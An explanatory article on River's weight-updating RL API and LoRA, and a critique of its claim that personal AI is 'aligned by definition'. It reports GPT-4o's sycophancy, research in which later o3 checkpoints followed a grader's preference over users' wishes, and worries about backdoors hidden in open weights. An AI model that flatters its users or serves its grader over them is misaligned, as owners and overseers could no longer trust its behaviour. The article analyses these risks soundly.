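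In late November @ibab announced that River's revenue had reached a pace of $100 million a year. Companies usually calculate this by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, which would mean about $8.3 million in that month. That would be a lot for a company less than six months after its launch, but the figure is River's own and doesn't mean the company has earned $100 million. It also leaves out what River spends on computing.

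Stanciuc relayed the claim that a complex reinforcement learning run takes 15 to 20 minutes through River's service, and noted that nobody had tested it independently. Babuschkin made a narrower claim to General Catalyst, that River can "implement" such a run in that time with a coding agent. That describes writing the code for a run, which is very different from finishing one. River also advertises a cost advantage of two to four times over closed models, a figure that must depend heavily on the task and the comparison model.

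### How the River API works

An API lets one program use another. With a typical AI API, a developer sends a prompt and the model returns text, but the model doesn't change. The River API also lets the developer update the model's weights.

Suppose a company wants a small model that turns its employees' questions into database queries. One common form of reinforcement learning would go like this:

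1. The developer's program sends a question to the model, which writes 16 different queries.
2. The program runs each query and scores it 1 if it returns the right data and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 queries were right, the average is 0.25, so each right query gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The API adjusts the weights to make the queries with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.
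5. The updated model gets the next question.

If all 16 queries are right, or all are wrong, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. So the developer needs questions that the model gets right some of the time, along with a reliable way to score the answers.

River runs the underlying training infrastructure, which includes keeping the copy of the model that generates answers consistent with the copy that is trained on them. If the two assign different probabilities to the same text, each update corrects a slightly different model from the one that produced the mistake, and over many steps the errors can ruin a training run.

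The service relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, BA, is a grid of corrections the same size as W, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B have 131,072 weights (4,096 × 16 × 2), or 0.8% as many as W.

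The number 16 is the add-on's rank. It limits what the add-on can do, because every correction has to be a mixture of the same 16 patterns, but that is often enough to teach a model a narrow task or a style. With LoRA, only the add-on has to be sent between the machines that train the model and the machines that run it, and many customers can share one copy of the underlying model. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that LoRA lets a developer sample from a model while updating it "with very low overhead". LoRA could matter even more for personal AI, since giving each of a million people a full copy of a large model would be prohibitively expensive.

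Babuschkin also said that customers could use the API to compete with the best training runs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Thinking Machines, a competitor, has published good evidence that fine-tuning can do this on narrow tasks. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes a fine-tuned open-weight model that beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 at writing database queries, on an expert-verified version of BIRD, a standard collection of such problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, but that may not matter to a company that only needs database queries.

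The researchers attributed their success largely to the training data. Thinking Machines identifies wrong answers in the standard training set as the main thing that had been holding models back. Reinforcement learning had been training the models to match those wrong answers. Experts can correct the answers for database queries, but it is much harder to say what the correct answers would be for an agent that is supposed to act in somebody's interest.

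### The personal agent

Babuschkin acknowledges that the API is not yet the personal AI described in the launch letter. He told General Catalyst that it takes a lot of data and some programming, so it is "not yet useful for every individual". The goal is an agent that learns continually from its owner. If the owner asked it to write code differently or speak more casually, the request would change the agent's weights. "That's not really possible today," he said, but he expects research to make it possible.

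Existing chatbots can already save a preference as a note and read it before they answer. Changing the weights could instead make the agent better at what its owner wants, without a growing list of reminders to look up. It is also riskier, because nobody can read a preference from 131,072 numbers the way a person can read a note and delete it. Training on new material can also damage what a model already knows, a problem continual-learning researchers have worked on for years.

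Babuschkin mentioned two methods that River is exploring. In online reinforcement learning, the model would train continuously on its interactions with the user, which he compared to a recommendation system. In on-policy self-distillation, the model acts as its own teacher. For example, it can already write casual replies when given the instruction "be more casual". Training then pushes the same model to reply that way without the instruction.

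River plans hardware too. It is building devices that let a personal AI "sit close to the person it serves", as Stanciuc put it.

### The case for spreading control

River's political argument is stronger than its argument about alignment. Babuschkin told General Catalyst that no single big company should control all of AI and decide what people may do with it. He had seen that kind of control at xAI, where one line in Grok's system prompt made it disregard sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump for every user. He didn't mention that episode in the interview, but it supports his case better than anything he did mention, because a person who holds the weights and writes the prompt doesn't have to trust a stranger's edits.

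Owning a model also protects people from unwanted changes. When a company rents a model, the supplier can alter it, raise the price or withdraw it. Babuschkin added that firms that let the big labs train on their data are giving away much of what makes their businesses work.

Babuschkin argues for free weights on grounds of fairness. Language models learn from what people all over the world have written, so he thinks the result should go back to everyone, and he said that River should release the weights of any model it trains from scratch. This is a promise about future models, because the company is concentrating on fine-tuning other people's models for now. Many of the best open models come from China, and Babuschkin worries that Chinese labs could stop releasing them or hide unwanted behaviours in the weights. He wants much better American open models.

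Babuschkin's own forecast raises a problem for the argument. He expects open models to handle most of the world's AI use within four or five years, though he stressed how uncertain that is. But he could also imagine a split in which "very capable, superintelligent AIs" stay closed and only governments and large corporations can use them, while everybody else has open models. In that case, even if River succeeded completely, the most powerful systems would still belong to a few organisations. Widespread open models would still usefully make people less dependent on those organisations for everyday work, but they might do little to stop one of them from misusing a superintelligence.

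The launch letter conflates the problem of who gives an AI its orders with the problem of whether the AI faithfully carries them out. Even a complete answer to concentrated power would solve only the first.

### Aligned by definition

River's central claim in the letter is roughly that an AI is aligned by definition if it knows you, understands your goals and can be trusted to act in your interest. On this view, safety is part of building a good personal AI rather than a separate problem to solve afterwards.

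The definition is reasonable, but the words "can be trusted" assume what alignment research is trying to achieve. An AI that can be trusted is aligned by definition, and researchers still have to work out how to build one.

River's methods could plausibly deliver the other two parts. An agent that learns from someone every day will probably come to know that person well and get better at predicting what they want, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. Con artists also study their victims' goals, and they become more dangerous as they understand those goals better.

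The claim contains a good idea. A large lab that trains one model for everybody has to settle on behaviour that suits people on average, which may not fit any particular person. An owner who corrects their own agent supplies better information about what they want. If misalignment came mainly from AI companies knowing too little about their users, personal AI would do a lot to fix it. But much of the evidence on misalignment concerns models that have plenty of information about what people want and still learn to do something else.

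River has no publicly known safety policy as of December 2026. Babuschkin called safety research critical when he left xAI, but he does not discuss it in the published version of his General Catalyst interview. The closest he comes is his worry about behaviours hidden in Chinese weights. That worry is hard to reconcile with the letter, because an agent built on such a model could know its owner intimately and still have the hidden behaviour.

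### Learning to please

People don't always approve of what is good for them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them. OpenAI saw this happen after it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Results from standard tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

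Online reinforcement learning from a single owner's reactions would use the same kind of signal, with less to balance it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could sometimes make the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because millions of them were talking to the same model and comparing its answers. If every owner has a different agent, nobody else will see an agent telling its owner to quit their job.

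River could reduce the risk by asking owners to judge advice weeks later, when they know how it turned out, or by requiring each agent to pass a fixed set of tests after every update. Self-distillation may also be less prone to the problem, since it works from an explicit request rather than optimizing for approval. But these are all precautions against misalignment in a personal AI, and they would be unnecessary if personal AI were aligned by definition, as the letter claims.

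A related problem is that an agent may learn to serve its grader instead of its owner. Owners won't grade thousands of their agent's actions by hand, so a program or another model will have to do much of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, then checked which preference it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's.

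The design is useful because the two sets of wishes usually overlap. If a grader and a user both want working code, a model that writes it could be serving either. By separating the wishes, the researchers could see which one the model was following. The result shows that more training can move a model away from its users' wishes even when it knows them, so an agent could meet River's condition of understanding its owner's goals and still put its grader's wishes first. But the result comes from one run of one model, with beliefs the researchers had planted, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a finished product.

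### Other people

Some owners will want to cheat or hurt people, and an agent that helps them still fits the letter's definition of aligned. Developers normally train models to refuse such requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. River can monitor its own service for abuse, but it will have much less control over weights that customers download and run elsewhere, and it won't be able to apply quick fixes to them as xAI could with Grok.

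Trouble can also arise among agents whose owners mean no harm. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everybody.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate, for example by taking only a fair share of something, or to defect by taking more. The first number in each cell is the payoff to A's owner, and the second is the payoff to B's.

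| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A's owner gets 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If B defects, A's owner gets 1 from defecting and nothing from cooperating. Defecting is better for A's owner either way, so a loyal agent defects. B's agent reasons the same way, and each owner ends up with 1 when both could have had 3, even though both agents understood their owners and were loyal to them. A single agent working for both owners would cooperate, because that gives the highest total, 6.

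The outcome isn't inevitable. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability d, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) to each owner on average. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more, so agents that are likely enough to meet again can sustain it. Enforceable contracts can also make cooperation possible between strangers, and many owners would tell their agents to play fair anyway.

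*Worse Together* doesn't justify handing everything to one agent, either. Whoever controlled that agent would have the kind of power that Babuschkin started River to oppose, and could use it to favour some users over others. If he is right that control should be spread widely, people will need rules for how their agents treat each other and ways to enforce them, which making each agent more loyal to its owner won't provide.
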